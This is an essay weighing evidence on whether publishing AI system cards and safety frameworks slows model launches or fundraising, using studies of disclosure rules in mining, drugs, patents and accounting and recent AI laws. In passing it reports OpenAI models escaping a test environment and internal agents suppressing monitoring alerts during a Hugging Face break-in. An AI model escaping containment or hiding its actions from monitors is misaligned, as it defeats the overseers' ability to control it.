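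A short model card probably helps most when users know almost nothing about the model. Someone browsing thousands of free models may choose one because its card explains what it does. A company considering Claude or GPT can run its own trial and talk to the developer's sales staff. If a system card affects that decision, it is more likely to do so through the buyer's lawyers and security team, and download counts don't measure that effect.

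### Documentation and model reuse

A much larger observational study of cards found a similar pattern. For *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026) downloaded 1.58 million documentation files from Hugging Face. They scored each card by how many words it shared with a draft standard for AI documentation and compared the scores with download counts.

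The correlations come from small samples. Among 16 models with very different numbers of downloads, the rank correlation was 0.31, below the roughly 0.5 needed for significance by the usual standard with so few models. A broader sample of about 90 models gave 0.33, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Among the most popular models, the correlation was −0.04, which is practically zero.

Frontier models resemble the popular group most closely, so this result gives little reason to expect a better system card to attract many more users. Bajcsy and Keyrouz suggest that the developers of the most popular models all document them adequately. If so, the lack of correlation shows only that small differences in documentation above that level don't matter much.

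The scoring method is also crude. A long card will share more words with the standard than a short one, even if the long card is badly written, and a developer could raise its score by copying headings from the template. The method can't distinguish a card that reports a serious safety failure from one that only uses the word "limitations". Like the model-card experiment, the study did not measure launch delays or funding.

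### Disclosure on Kickstarter

A study of the crowdfunding platform Kickstarter provides rare evidence that disclosure can reduce funding. Since 29 August 2023, Kickstarter has required creators to say how their projects use AI. In *How to Disclose?*, Wang and Liang (2026) studied 35,832 projects that ended in the year before or the year after the rule. They used keywords to identify AI-related projects and difference in differences to compare them with the rest.

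After the rule, funding for AI-related projects fell by 39.8% relative to other projects (95% confidence interval roughly 28% to 50%, calculated from the standard error), and the number of backers fell by 23.9%. The two groups had followed similar trends before the rule, which makes it more plausible that the rule caused the change.

There is still reason to doubt that disclosure explains the whole fall in funding. After the rule, 1,220 projects disclosed that they used AI, and the keywords picked out 1,185 of them. But the keywords identified about 15% of all projects as AI-related, which would be roughly 3,000 after the rule if that share stayed constant. Only about 40% of those projects would then have disclosed using AI. If the whole fall came from the projects that disclosed, their funding must have dropped by about 73%. That is possible, but it seems more likely that backers were also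 becoming more hostile to AI in general. The method can't separate that change from the effect of the rule if both happened at about the same time.

Projects lost less when the creator's disclosure of AI use was specific and sounded personal and honest. They lost more when AI did most of the work or when the tone was excessively positive. Wang and Liang confirmed these patterns in four online experiments that randomly showed people different versions of real disclosures. Vague or gushing statements made readers suspect the creator of exaggerating, and they then thought the creator less competent.

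Those experiments are more convincing than the Kickstarter comparison because random assignment rules out a general change in attitudes as the explanation. But the participants only said how willing they would be to pledge money, which can differ from what people do with their own savings.

The results apply only loosely to frontier developers. Kickstarter backers learned that someone they were paying for creative work had used AI, whereas Anthropic's investors already know that it makes AI. A typical project in the sample also raised only about $1,700, and its backers had little information beyond the project page. A large investor in an AI developer can ask for a private briefing.

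The finding about style may apply better to AI system cards. A developer that gives exact test results in its card and admits what it doesn't know could reassure investors more than one that fills the card with confident praise for its own safeguards. A researcher could test this cheaply by showing professional investors different versions of the same card and asking how much they would pay for the company's shares.

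## What disclosure rules did in medicine, patents, accounting and mining

Laws in other industries have required some companies, but not similar ones, to disclose information, so researchers can compare how the two groups changed. Of the five main studies of such laws, one on American mines is closest in subject to system cards because it concerns safety records. Another, on drug companies, is the most relevant to whether disclosure affects raising capital.

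### Safety records in mining companies' reports

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is mainly a financial reform law, but one section covers mines. *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011), a rule from the US securities regulator (the SEC), requires mine operators registered with the SEC to include safety violations, penalties and deaths in their regular financial reports. They must also file a separate notice when they receive certain serious orders, such as a warning of imminent danger. The mine safety agency had been posting these facts on its website since 2000, so the rule only made investors more likely to see them.

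*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to report with mines whose owners were not registered with the regulator. An earlier version, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (2016), reports that safety citations per hour of inspection fell by 11% at the mines with reporting owners, relative to the other mines. Injuries that killed or permanently disabled a worker, or caused at least a week's absence, fell by 13%.

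The improvement came with a 7.1% fall in coal output per hour of work at the reporting owners' mines, relative to the rest. The 0.9% figure in the abstract, labelled a fall in productivity, is the rise in labour costs as a share of revenue. The researchers assumed a wage of $25 an hour, a coal price of $50 a ton and output of four tons an hour, which makes labour 12.5% of revenue. A 7.1% increase in labour costs is therefore about 0.9% of revenue.

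The main objection is that public anger might have pushed listed companies to improve safety more than private owners even without the rule, which Congress passed after an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine killed 29 people in April 2010. To test this, the researchers looked at a 2006 law that also followed mining disasters but applied to every mine. Listed companies and private owners had responded to that law in the same way, and the two groups had also followed similar trends before 2010. These findings make the objection much weaker, although the public reaction in 2010 could still have differed from the one in 2006.

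The share price results come closest to isolating the effect of publication, because the agency published the same kind of order before and after the rule. Before the rule, mine owners' shares barely moved relative to the market in the five trading days after the agency posted an imminent danger order on its website. Once owners also had to file a notice, their shares fell by an average of 0.70%. Shares fell by an average of 2.0% over two days after a company's first notice, compared with about 0.6% after later ones. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings more than twice as much when a company filed a notice, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*.

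That comparison is less reliable than the one for injuries. Investors may have reacted more strongly after the rule because the 2010 disaster had made them more worried about mine safety. The average reactions before and after the rule also differ by 0.83 percentage points, which is statistically significant only by a lenient standard. Still, the result suggests that investors can punish a company when a fact that was already public appears somewhere more prominent.

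The regulator had expected compliance to cost little because companies could copy the data from the agency's website. The large cost was the drop in output, which probably came from extra attention to safety. That drop isn't a direct cost of publishing the data, but a legislator would still weigh it against the injuries the rule prevented.

*Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* found a similar trade-off after inspectors cited mines for flagrant violations. Injuries fell by 20% and productivity by 6%, and the lost output was worth 1.3 times the savings from fewer injuries. The study was about penalties rather than disclosure, but it supports the idea that safer mining is slower.

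If publicity led Anthropic to spend an extra 0.9% of its revenue on safety work, the extra work would cost about $150 million a quarter, nearly 190 times the assumed cost of writing its 319-page system card. Nothing suggests that the percentage would be the same in AI, but the example shows that safety work prompted by disclosure could easily cost more than writing the documentation.

### Drug trials and the decision to list

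Until 2007, private American drug companies could usually keep their trial results secret. The Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act then required them to publish summary results for trials in Phase 2 or later. Phase 1 trials mainly test whether a drug is safe, while Phase 2 trials begin to test whether it works.

Aghamolla and Thakor (2022), in *Do Mandatory Disclosure Requirements for Private Firms Increase the Propensity of Going Public?*, studied whether the law led more private companies to list on the stock market. They compared companies by the share of their drugs that had reached Phase 2 or later in 2006, because the law had a greater effect on companies with a larger share. The accepted manuscript (2021) covers 1,264 private companies from 2004 to 2009, and 53 of them listed.

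The average likelihood of listing rose from 2.5% before the law to 4.6% afterwards among the tenth of companies with the largest share of later-stage drugs, but stayed at 1.6% among the tenth with the smallest share. Across the whole sample, an increase of one standard deviation in exposure to the law raised the likelihood by 1.3 percentage points, or 41% of its average before the law.

More companies raised money from the public, but they weren't necessarily better off. Suppose listing would save a company $10 million in funding costs but force it to reveal secrets to its competitors, which would lose it $15 million. It would stay private. If a law then made every company reveal those secrets, the company would lose the $15 million either way, so it would list to save the $10 million. It would still be $5 million worse off than before the law.

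The evidence fits this explanation. The increase in listings was concentrated among companies that had disclosed little before the law and those with more competing drugs in the same area. Secrecy was probably most valuable to these companies. The study measured whether companies listed, so it can't show whether disclosure lowered their cost of capital.

Companies that listed because of the law later started fewer drug projects of their own and suspended more existing ones. They also bought more late-stage drugs, which are less likely to fail. Aghamolla and Thakor suggest that managers of listed companies fear shareholders will blame them for failures that were just bad luck. Disclosure could therefore slow a company's research by changing who owns the company, even if publishing the results took almost no time.

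With only 53 listings, a few unusual companies could affect the result. The law also gave the drug regulator new powers, such as requiring extra trials of approved drugs, and the financial crisis fell within the study period. Aghamolla and Thakor therefore ran a second test in Germany, where only 5% to 10% of private companies had been publishing their accounts as required. After a 2006 reform introduced serious fines, more than 90% complied, and German companies became more likely to list than similar companies elsewhere in the EU. This makes the general finding more credible, although accounts reveal much less about a product than a drug trial does.

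### Waiting for competitors' results

The same 2007 law also affected how drug companies chose research projects. *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (Hsu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that they suspended more projects and started fewer new ones after the law passed, mainly because they could learn from competitors' failures. Companies with little money responded most strongly. The share of Phase 2 trials that companies abandoned rose fourfold between 2007 and 2012, according to a summary by NEOMA (2025), the business school where one of the researchers works.

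Abandoning a trial can be good for everyone if a competitor has already shown that the approach doesn't work. NEOMA also reports that serious side effects fell by 50% for drugs developed between 2007 and 2017. But the researchers estimated that patients lost 7.6 million years of healthy life because some companies cut back their trials. That estimate assumes those companies could have kept pace with the rest of the industry, so it is much less certain than the rise in abandoned projects.

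A later rule offers more direct evidence about speed. In 2017 the regulator tightened its deadlines for publishing trial results and extended the requirement to drugs it hadn't approved. *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, by Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues, compares trials before and after that change.

| Measure | Before the 2017 rule | After |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 2 results public within two years | 68% | 78% |
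| The same, for unsuccessful trials only | 60% | 75% |
| Median length of a Phase 2 trial | About 700 days | About 900 days |
| Phase 1 trials followed by another trial within a year | Nearly 70% | Under 50% |
| Average number of sites in cancer trials after two years | About 8 | Under 4 |

Cunningham and colleagues think companies slowed down because they expected to learn from each other. In their model, a drug has an ordinary chance of success, p, and there is a chance, ρ, that its result must match that of a competitor's similar drug. Once the competitor publishes its result, the company can revise its estimate:

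chance after a competitor's success = ρ + (1 − ρ)p

chance after a competitor's failure = (1 − ρ)p

Suppose p is 30% and ρ is 50%. The company's chance of success is then 65% if the competitor succeeds and 15% if the competitor fails. If a trial costs $20 million and a successful drug is worth $100 million, running the trial immediately has an expected value of $10 million. If the company waits, it would run the trial only if the competitor succeeds, which happens 30% of the time. The trial would then have an expected value of $45 million, so waiting is worth $13.5 million, ignoring the cost of the delay and any sales lost to the competitor. If the competitor's result stayed secret, the company would learn nothing by waiting.

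This study mostly compares one period with another and has no comparison group of companies that were not subject to the rule, so rising costs or new trial methods could also have slowed companies down. Some evidence suggests that companies waited deliberately. They were less likely to start a Phase 2 trial when many related trials had finished but not yet reported their results, though only from 2017 onwards. This makes deliberate waiting a plausible explanation but doesn't show that it caused the whole 200-day increase.

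If disclosure rules did slow companies down, the ones that slowed were those expecting to read other companies' results, and the time needed to write and publish results was not the cause. A comparison of open and secretive companies could miss this kind of delay, because a company's openness would slow its competitors, not itself.

Drug companies also seem to think that publishing trial results helps their competitors. Kao (2022), in *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition*, found that companies in more competitive markets were less likely to publish their results, as the theory of proprietary costs predicts.

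### Patents and faster licensing

Early publication can also help a company find a business partner. American patent applications used to stay secret until the patent office granted the patent. A law then required applications filed from 29 November 2000 to be published 18 months after filing (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2018, *Patent Publication and Technology Spillovers*).

Hegde and Luo (2018), in *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas*, compared how soon owners licensed biomedical inventions from before and after the law, meaning that they let another company use the invention for payment. After the law, companies agreed licences about 10 months sooner on average. They were also more likely to agree them before the patent office granted the patent, and shortly after the 18-month publication date.

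Earlier licence income reduces the amount a company must raise from investors. If investors demand a 20% annual return, receiving a $5 million payment 10 months sooner is worth about $0.7 million. This is the clearest financial benefit in the five studies, although it came from business partners rather than cheaper investment.

The law took effect just as the dot-com boom was ending, so the change in the market could explain some of the difference. But it wouldn't explain why companies signed licences soon after the 18-month mark. Inventors also seem to have found early publication tolerable. The great majority of those who could have kept their applications secret chose not to, according to Georgia Tech's account of a study by Stuart Graham and Deepak Hegde.

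Competitors benefited from the law as well. In *Patent Publication and Innovation*, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu compared American patents with European patents on the same inventions, because the law didn't affect the European ones. After the law took effect, inventors cited the American patents sooner and more often, and companies seemed to duplicate less of each other's research. Companies that had waited one standard deviation longer for their patents increased their research spending by 4%. That increase is an average, so some companies could still have lost from the law, especially those whose competitors learned the most.

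A published patent application can lead to a patent, which lets its owner sue anyone who copies the invention. A system card gives no such protection, so an AI developer that reveals a useful training method in one has much more to fear from competitors and less chance of selling a licence.

### The burden on smaller companies

European countries require companies above a certain size to publish their financial statements, but the thresholds vary by country. In *Reporting Regulation and Corporate Innovation*, Breuer, Leuz and Vanhaverbeke (2025) used these thresholds to compare industries where the rules forced more companies to publish with industries where they forced fewer. They report that the rules reduced the number of innovating companies and the average company's spending on innovation, but not an industry's total spending on it.

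Smaller companies were more likely to cut back. Competitors, suppliers and customers learned from the published accounts, and the larger ones benefited most. Breuer and colleagues conclude that the rules seem to have concentrated innovation in fewer, mostly larger companies. Large companies may be better at using the accounts because they have staff to study competitors and money to act on what they find.

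The researchers acknowledge that this result might be specific to Europe. They found a similar effect in Germany by comparing local markets before and after the country began enforcing its disclosure rules. In a VoxEU article, however, they note that this method misses what companies learn from others outside their own area, so it mainly captures the harm. Other European research reviewed by Aghamolla and Thakor found that publishing accounts made it easier to raise outside money and led more new companies to enter a market. Some small companies may therefore have gained funding while others lost their competitive advantage.

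The US accounting reforms of 2002 show how a fixed cost can hurt small companies. Under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a company must document and test the procedures behind its financial reports, and an outside auditor must check management's assessment of them. Companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands could postpone this work. In *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, Iliev (2010) used that threshold to separate the rule's effect from other changes at the time.

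Iliev found that section 404 made companies report profits more cautiously but also imposed real costs. On balance, it reduced the market value of small companies, which made it more expensive for them to raise money by selling shares.

The result applies mainly to companies near the threshold, and some of them may have tried to stay below it. More importantly for AI, section 404 combines publication with extensive internal testing and auditing, so the lower market value can't be due to publication alone. This resembles the AI compliance estimates in which testing accounts for most of the cost.

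Later research hasn't settled whether the Sarbanes-Oxley reforms did more harm than good. *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) cites two 2010 studies suggesting that companies invested less and took fewer risks. But *SOX after Ten Years*, a review of the research, found the evidence on risk-taking inconclusive. Financial reports seemed to improve after the reforms, but there was only weak evidence that the reforms were the cause.

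### How far the results carry over to frontier AI

Whether these results apply to AI depends on four things: whether outsiders can verify the facts, how useful those facts are to competitors, how quickly products change and how large the companies are. The table compares the five cases with frontier AI.

| Information disclosed | Can outsiders verify it? | Value to competitors | Speed of change | Companies affected |
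|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine safety records | Yes, government inspectors record violations | Low | Slow | Mostly large |
| Drug trial results | Partly, the trial design is public | High | Slow | Private, often without revenue |
| Patent applications | Largely, experts can test the invention | High, but patents limit copying | Moderate | All sizes |
| European company accounts | Largely | Moderate | Yearly reports | Smaller companies most affected |
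| Section 404 reports | Yes, auditors check them | Low | Yearly reports | Small companies near the threshold |
| Frontier AI safety documents | Only in part | Low for most test results, high for research methods | Fast | Very large |

Verification is the biggest obstacle to applying the mining result to AI. Government inspectors visit underground mines at least four times a year, and mine owners have to report their serious citations even if investors wouldn't consider them important. An AI developer usually chooses its own tests and decides which results to include. Allmendinger and colleagues found that the companies involved reported fewer than 2% of AI incidents. If a developer can improve its published record by leaving things out, publicity gives it less reason to improve the model.

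The mining result probably applies better to findings by outside evaluators. Allmendinger and colleagues cite an independent audit that found AI systems made more errors for some groups than for others, after which the providers narrowed the gaps. Putting evaluators' findings in a listed developer's financial reports would closely resemble the mining rule. This could make the developer safer, but bad results that few investors would otherwise have noticed might also lower its share price.

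Most safety documents probably help competitors less than the drug results suggest. A company that learns of a competitor's failed trial can abandon a similar drug, which might save it years of work. An AI developer can't learn how to train a better model from a competitor's poor score on a test for dangerous hacking. Details of a new research method could be as valuable as a trial result, and Anthropic removed details of this kind from METR's report.

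The 200-day delay is unlikely to carry over to AI launches because AI models lose value quickly as newer ones replace them, while drugs can keep theirs for years. In the earlier example, a drug company would gain nothing by waiting if the delay cut the value of a successful drug from $100 million to less than about $82 million. At Anthropic's recent average of 26 days between releases, a developer that waited 200 days would miss nearly eight releases. Waiting would make more sense before an expensive research project, where a competitor's published failure could save a developer months of computing.

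The patent law's 18-month timetable would also be far too slow for AI. At Anthropic's release pace, information published 18 months after a launch would describe a model about 21 releases behind the latest. Publishing it that late would barely harm the developer, but it would be of little use to customers.

The harm to small companies is the least relevant finding for current AI laws, which mostly exempt small developers. When Anthropic listed, it was worth about 20,000 times the $75 million threshold that Iliev studied. The European evidence would matter much more if lawmakers extended the laws to smaller developers. Large developers would probably learn the most from each other's documents even if small ones stayed exempt, because large developers have more researchers to test new ideas.

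Size also limits how well the drug study's findings on capital apply to Anthropic. Many private drug companies have no revenue, so listing can greatly expand their access to money. Anthropic raised $65 billion privately six months before it listed. It had also been publishing long system cards before any law required them, whereas the drug disclosure law mainly affected companies that had disclosed little. The study would apply much better to a secretive developer that needs money.

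## Using disclosure laws to test for an effect

A developer that publishes by choice probably expects to gain from it or to lose little, so its experience is a poor guide to how publishing would affect a developer that prefers secrecy. A disclosure law makes the secretive developer publish too. If its launches then slow down or its funding terms get worse, while nothing similar happens to developers that were already publishing, the law is a plausible cause. Researchers have used this method to study mines and drug companies, and California's SB 53 lets them try it on frontier AI.

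The best law for testing this effect would force a large change on one group of developers and none on another. SB 53 forced only a small change. In the act's text, which AGORA reproduces, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but said that some developers' reports were inconsistent or insufficient. The law mostly added a deadline for the launch report and penalties for a company that breaks its own framework. Few developers went from publishing nothing to publishing a full report, so even a good study would have little change to measure.

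### What the three laws require

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its threshold of 10^26 operations applies to the original training run and later fine-tuning combined, and its $500 million revenue threshold applies to the previous year's combined sales of the developer and its affiliates. Large developers must summarise in their launch reports the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

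Only California's attorney general can sue for a penalty, and the penalties apply only to large developers. A smaller company that crosses the computing threshold must publish, but the act sets no fine if it doesn't.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* copies California's thresholds and launch report almost word for word. It also requires a large developer to file a statement about its ownership and contacts, and pay a share of the regulator's costs, before operating a frontier model in the state. That filing could delay a company's first launch under the law, but developers normally need to renew it only every two years, so it shouldn't slow every release.

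The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the rules in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions with the developer. If those fail, it can fine the company or make it withdraw a model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

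| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Computing threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations for the safety chapter |
| Revenue threshold for the heavier duties | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Due by launch | Public report | Public report | Confidential report, with a possible 15-day extension |
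| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |

The EU penalty comes from Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

California's maximum penalty is small next to the cost of a late launch. If a new model added only 2% to Anthropic's revenue from recent models, a one-day delay would cost about $3 million, three times the maximum penalty for one violation. A developer that cared only about money would launch without the report rather than delay. Most companies also care about their reputation and their relations with the state, but a law with such low penalties isn't a reliable test of how long a developer would wait to finish one.

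The EU's maximum fine is much larger, at 3% of annual turnover. At Anthropic's current rate of sales, that is about $2 billion, as much as the company would lose from a four-and-a-half-month delay to a model that would add 10% to sales. Delays caused by documentation are therefore more likely to show up in Europe. But the document due at launch there is confidential, so a European delay would mainly show the effect of reporting to a regulator rather than of publishing.

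The list of companies that signed the EU Code is a poor way to tell which developers face the law. ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching* reports that Meta refused to sign because of "legal uncertainties" and measures that it thought went beyond the act. Meta must still obey the act and show in some other way that it complies. Comparing signatories with Meta would reintroduce the self-selection that using a law is supposed to remove.

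### California's first year

The Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 report on SB 53, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), presents the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks for later policy, and advises California on how to implement it. Its summary notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. The report doesn't count the developers that complied, give an example of a delayed launch or compare release intervals. Those omissions are reasonable in a guide to implementation, but they mean outsiders have to work from the companies' own records.

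There doesn't seem to be an official list of who complied either. Americans for Responsible Innovation objected in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to check compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group wants stricter federal rules, but its description fits the act, which doesn't require an audit of the public reports. From 1 January 2027, California's emergency services office must publish an annual summary under the law, but it will cover safety incidents, not launch dates.

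The share of American launches with a card by launch day rose only slightly. Six of the ten launches in 2025 with known dates had one, as did four of the six in 2026. Both of the late cards in 2026 were xAI's, though a shorter report could have satisfied the law. Google and xAI had published cards at launch in November 2025, about six weeks before SB 53 took effect. They may have been preparing for the law, which the governor had signed in September. If so, a study that counts all of 2025 as before the law would miss part of its effect.

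Zhu compared safety framework revisions completed before and after the law took effect. Developers did not clearly identify 60% of the material changes in the earlier revisions and 67% in the later ones. Zhu draws no conclusion about cause because one group had only three revisions and the other had five.

xAI changed its framework in June 2026, and Zhu counted 44 material changes without finding any published account of them. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material modification. The act doesn't define "material", and Zhu's definition applies to individual commitments while the law applies to the whole framework, so this is a reason for the state to ask questions and not proof of a violation.

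No developer is known to have blamed SB 53 for a late launch. The delays that companies explained in 2026 involved government orders, missing safeguards and security incidents. A developer that wanted the law repealed would have had good reason to publicise a delay it caused, so the lack of such complaints is mild evidence that any delays from the law were short. But a company that had just told investors it was keeping pace with its rivals would have had a reason not to mention one.

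The law did not visibly deter investors either. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that put AI-related venture capital in California at $366 billion in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. Other states are not a sound comparison group, because a developer based in Texas that launches a frontier model in California has to publish the same report as a California developer. Investors therefore can't avoid the law by choosing companies elsewhere.

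### The complaint about GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. Forlini (2026) explains in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the complaint rests on OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May. In it, OpenAI said it would assess each new model for risks of hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, then place the model in one of three tiers for each risk.

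The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra contain no such tiers. SB 53 lets companies write their own rules but penalises large ones for not following them. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said its older Preparedness Framework was still the basis of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices fitted particular regulations. It had assessed the models under the older framework and given Astra the highest rating for hacking.

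OpenAI's answer is weakest on loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for that risk, although OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment in July. The legal question is probably whether the newer framework is the one SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow. Forlini describes that framework as the policy document the law requires, while Mondaq calls it voluntary. A court would have to decide, and only the attorney general can bring the case.

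Publishing the tiers would have taken almost no time, since four categories with one number each would fit in a five-line table. The assessments behind them could take weeks, particularly for loss of control, where testers have fewer established methods. OpenAI may have left out the tiers because it hadn't finished the assessments, in which case the obstacle was testing, or it may have assigned them privately and worried about how readers would react. The public record fits either explanation.

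The complaint also shows why a study of release dates could mislead. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI avoided a delay to Astra partly by leaving out something it had promised, so a finding that SB 53 caused no delay would be weak evidence about the effect of full compliance. The maximum penalty for three violations is $3 million, a little over an hour of OpenAI's revenue at its March 2026 rate. A study would need to record what each developer published as well as when.

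Enforcing a company's promises could also encourage it to promise less. There is little sign of this so far. In Zhu's data, 78% of the traced changes weakened or removed a commitment in revisions completed before the law, compared with 72% in those completed afterwards. The sample is small, and some companies may have weakened their frameworks in advance.

California's separate lawsuit against OpenAI is better evidence that candour can expose a developer to legal risk. The state sued in November over the July break-in at Hugging Face, alleging a public nuisance and deceptive business practices. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that agents it used internally had suppressed monitoring alerts, as well as a research report OpenAI published a month later. The state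 wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the challenged practices.

A lawyer for another developer could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer. But the state also criticised OpenAI for a lack of transparency and for misrepresenting its safety, so publishing nothing wouldn't be safe either. The break-in would have been enough to prompt a lawsuit even if OpenAI had published neither document.

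### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On 21 August 2026, about a month after it disclosed the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI as the first major developer to call for changes to the law, which it had once opposed. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to break into other companies' systems, and it asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development.

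OpenAI's earlier opposition to SB 53 was narrower than some accounts suggest. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* dates it to 2024, but lawmakers didn't introduce SB 53 until January 2025. The 2024 bill was SB 1047, a broader one that the governor vetoed. OpenAI wrote to the governor as the legislature was finishing SB 53, but didn't name the bill, according to Liberal.gr's *Οι νομοθέτες της Καλιφόρνια ψήφισαν νομοσχέδιο για την ασφάλεια της ΑΙ*, a Greek summary of TechCrunch's reporting. OpenAI argued that a company that met federal or European safety standards should count as complying with California's. It was objecting to duplicated rules and didn't say that publishing a system card delays a launch.

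OpenAI's change of position suggests that it found the law tolerable. It asked for extra duties after almost eight months of complying, whereas a company losing weeks on each launch would more likely have asked for a later deadline. But OpenAI had already been publishing system cards for years, so its experience is a poor guide to the burden on a developer that has never published safety documentation.

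The request is much weaker evidence about the burden of publishing more, because OpenAI asked for safeguards, namely monitoring and cybersecurity, rather than more disclosure. It had already decided to pay for more of these safeguards after the break-in, and a law would make its competitors pay too. OpenAI also needed to repair its reputation. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state thought the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, so supporting a wider law was an obvious way for OpenAI to show that it took the problem seriously.

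### A worked example with invented figures

If researchers had several years of reliable release dates, they could compare developers that SB 53 required to publish safety documentation for the first time with developers that had always published it.

| Average days between releases | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly covered developers | 80 | 85 | +5 |
| Existing publishers | 60 | 50 | −10 |

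The difference in differences is the first change minus the second:

estimate = (85 − 80) − (50 − 60) = 5 + 10 = +15 days

The researchers would assume that without the law, the newly covered developers would also have sped up by 10 days, to 70 days per release. Those developers took 85 days, so the law seems to have slowed them by 15 days per release.

That conclusion assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. AI-assisted research could easily make that assumption false. Suppose a chip shortage adds 5 days for everyone, and AI tools save the existing publishers 15 days but don't help the others. The newly covered developers would still go from 80 to 85 days and the existing publishers from 60 to 50, even though the law had no effect. The table shows three sets of causes that produce the same figures.

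| True effect of the law on newly covered developers | Change shared by both groups | AI speed-up among existing publishers only | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 days slower | −10 | 0 | +15 |
| None | +5 | −15 | +15 |
| 10 days faster | +15 | −25 | +15 |

In a real study, Anthropic would be in the comparison group, and its AI-assisted acceleration could make the law look harmful to other developers.

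Researchers usually check whether the two groups followed the same trend before the law. If the existing publishers were already cutting 10 days a year while the others stayed at 80 days, the old trend would account for 10 of the 15 days. But this check can't detect a speed-up that began at about the same time as the law. For that, researchers would need a separate measure of how much AI was helping each developer, such as the time needed for a standard research task.

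The estimated delay also depends on whether the researchers compare changes in days or in percentages. The existing publishers' gap fell by a sixth. If the newly covered developers' gap would also have fallen by a sixth without the law, it would have been about 67 days instead of 70, and the estimated delay would be 18 days.

Actual release dates give even less stable results. xAI is the closest thing to a newly covered developer, though it had already published some cards. The gap between Grok 4 and Grok 4.1 in 2025 was 131 days, and xAI's gaps between releases in 2026 averaged 88 days. Anthropic's average fell from 55 days to 26. Comparing the two changes gives an estimate of −14 days, which would mean that the law sped up xAI's releases. However, the 92-day gap between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 straddles the date the law took effect. Counting it in the earlier period changes the estimate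 to about +6 days, so neither figure deserves any confidence.

Including more developers would make it easier to distinguish an effect from chance. With two newly covered developers and three existing publishers, there are ten ways to choose which two are newly covered, so even the largest possible difference between the groups would arise by chance one time in ten. With three newly covered developers and four existing publishers, there are 35 ways, and the probability falls to 2.9%.

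Comparing launch dates for the same model in different places would avoid some of these problems. If a developer releases a model in the United States a week earlier than in the EU, its research speed can't explain the gap. Grok 4.5, for example, had a six-day gap. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of the confidential report from the effects of privacy law, translation and other local causes, but differences between Anthropic's and xAI's research would no longer affect the comparison.

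### The records that would settle it

Developers already have most of the information needed to measure a delay directly. For each launch, a researcher would want four dates:

- the day engineers finished the model
- the day the public card was ready
- the day all the other launch work was done
- the day customers got access

If the card was the last thing to be ready, the researcher should also ask what delayed it. The delay would count as publication if the developer was deciding which results to redact, but as testing if it was waiting for a biology test to finish.

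Regulators could collect these dates with little extra work. California's launch report must already include the release date, so lawmakers would only need to add the other three. New York's new office can write rules for additional reporting, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The EU's AI Office must already know how often signatories have used the 15-day extension for late reports. Publishing a yearly total would reveal no trade secrets and would show how often a report might otherwise have delayed a launch.

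Investors' offers are harder to collect because the terms are confidential. A researcher could ask professional investors to value a developer before reading its safety report, after reading it in confidence, and after learning that the company will publish it. Suppose the average valuations are $100 billion, $97 billion and $96 billion. The $3 billion drop is a reaction to the report's contents, which a careful investor might have discovered anyway. The further $1 billion drop is the cost of publishing the report, perhaps because competitors or lawyers will read it too. Publication would therefore mean selling 10.4% of the company instead of 10.3% to raise $10 billion.

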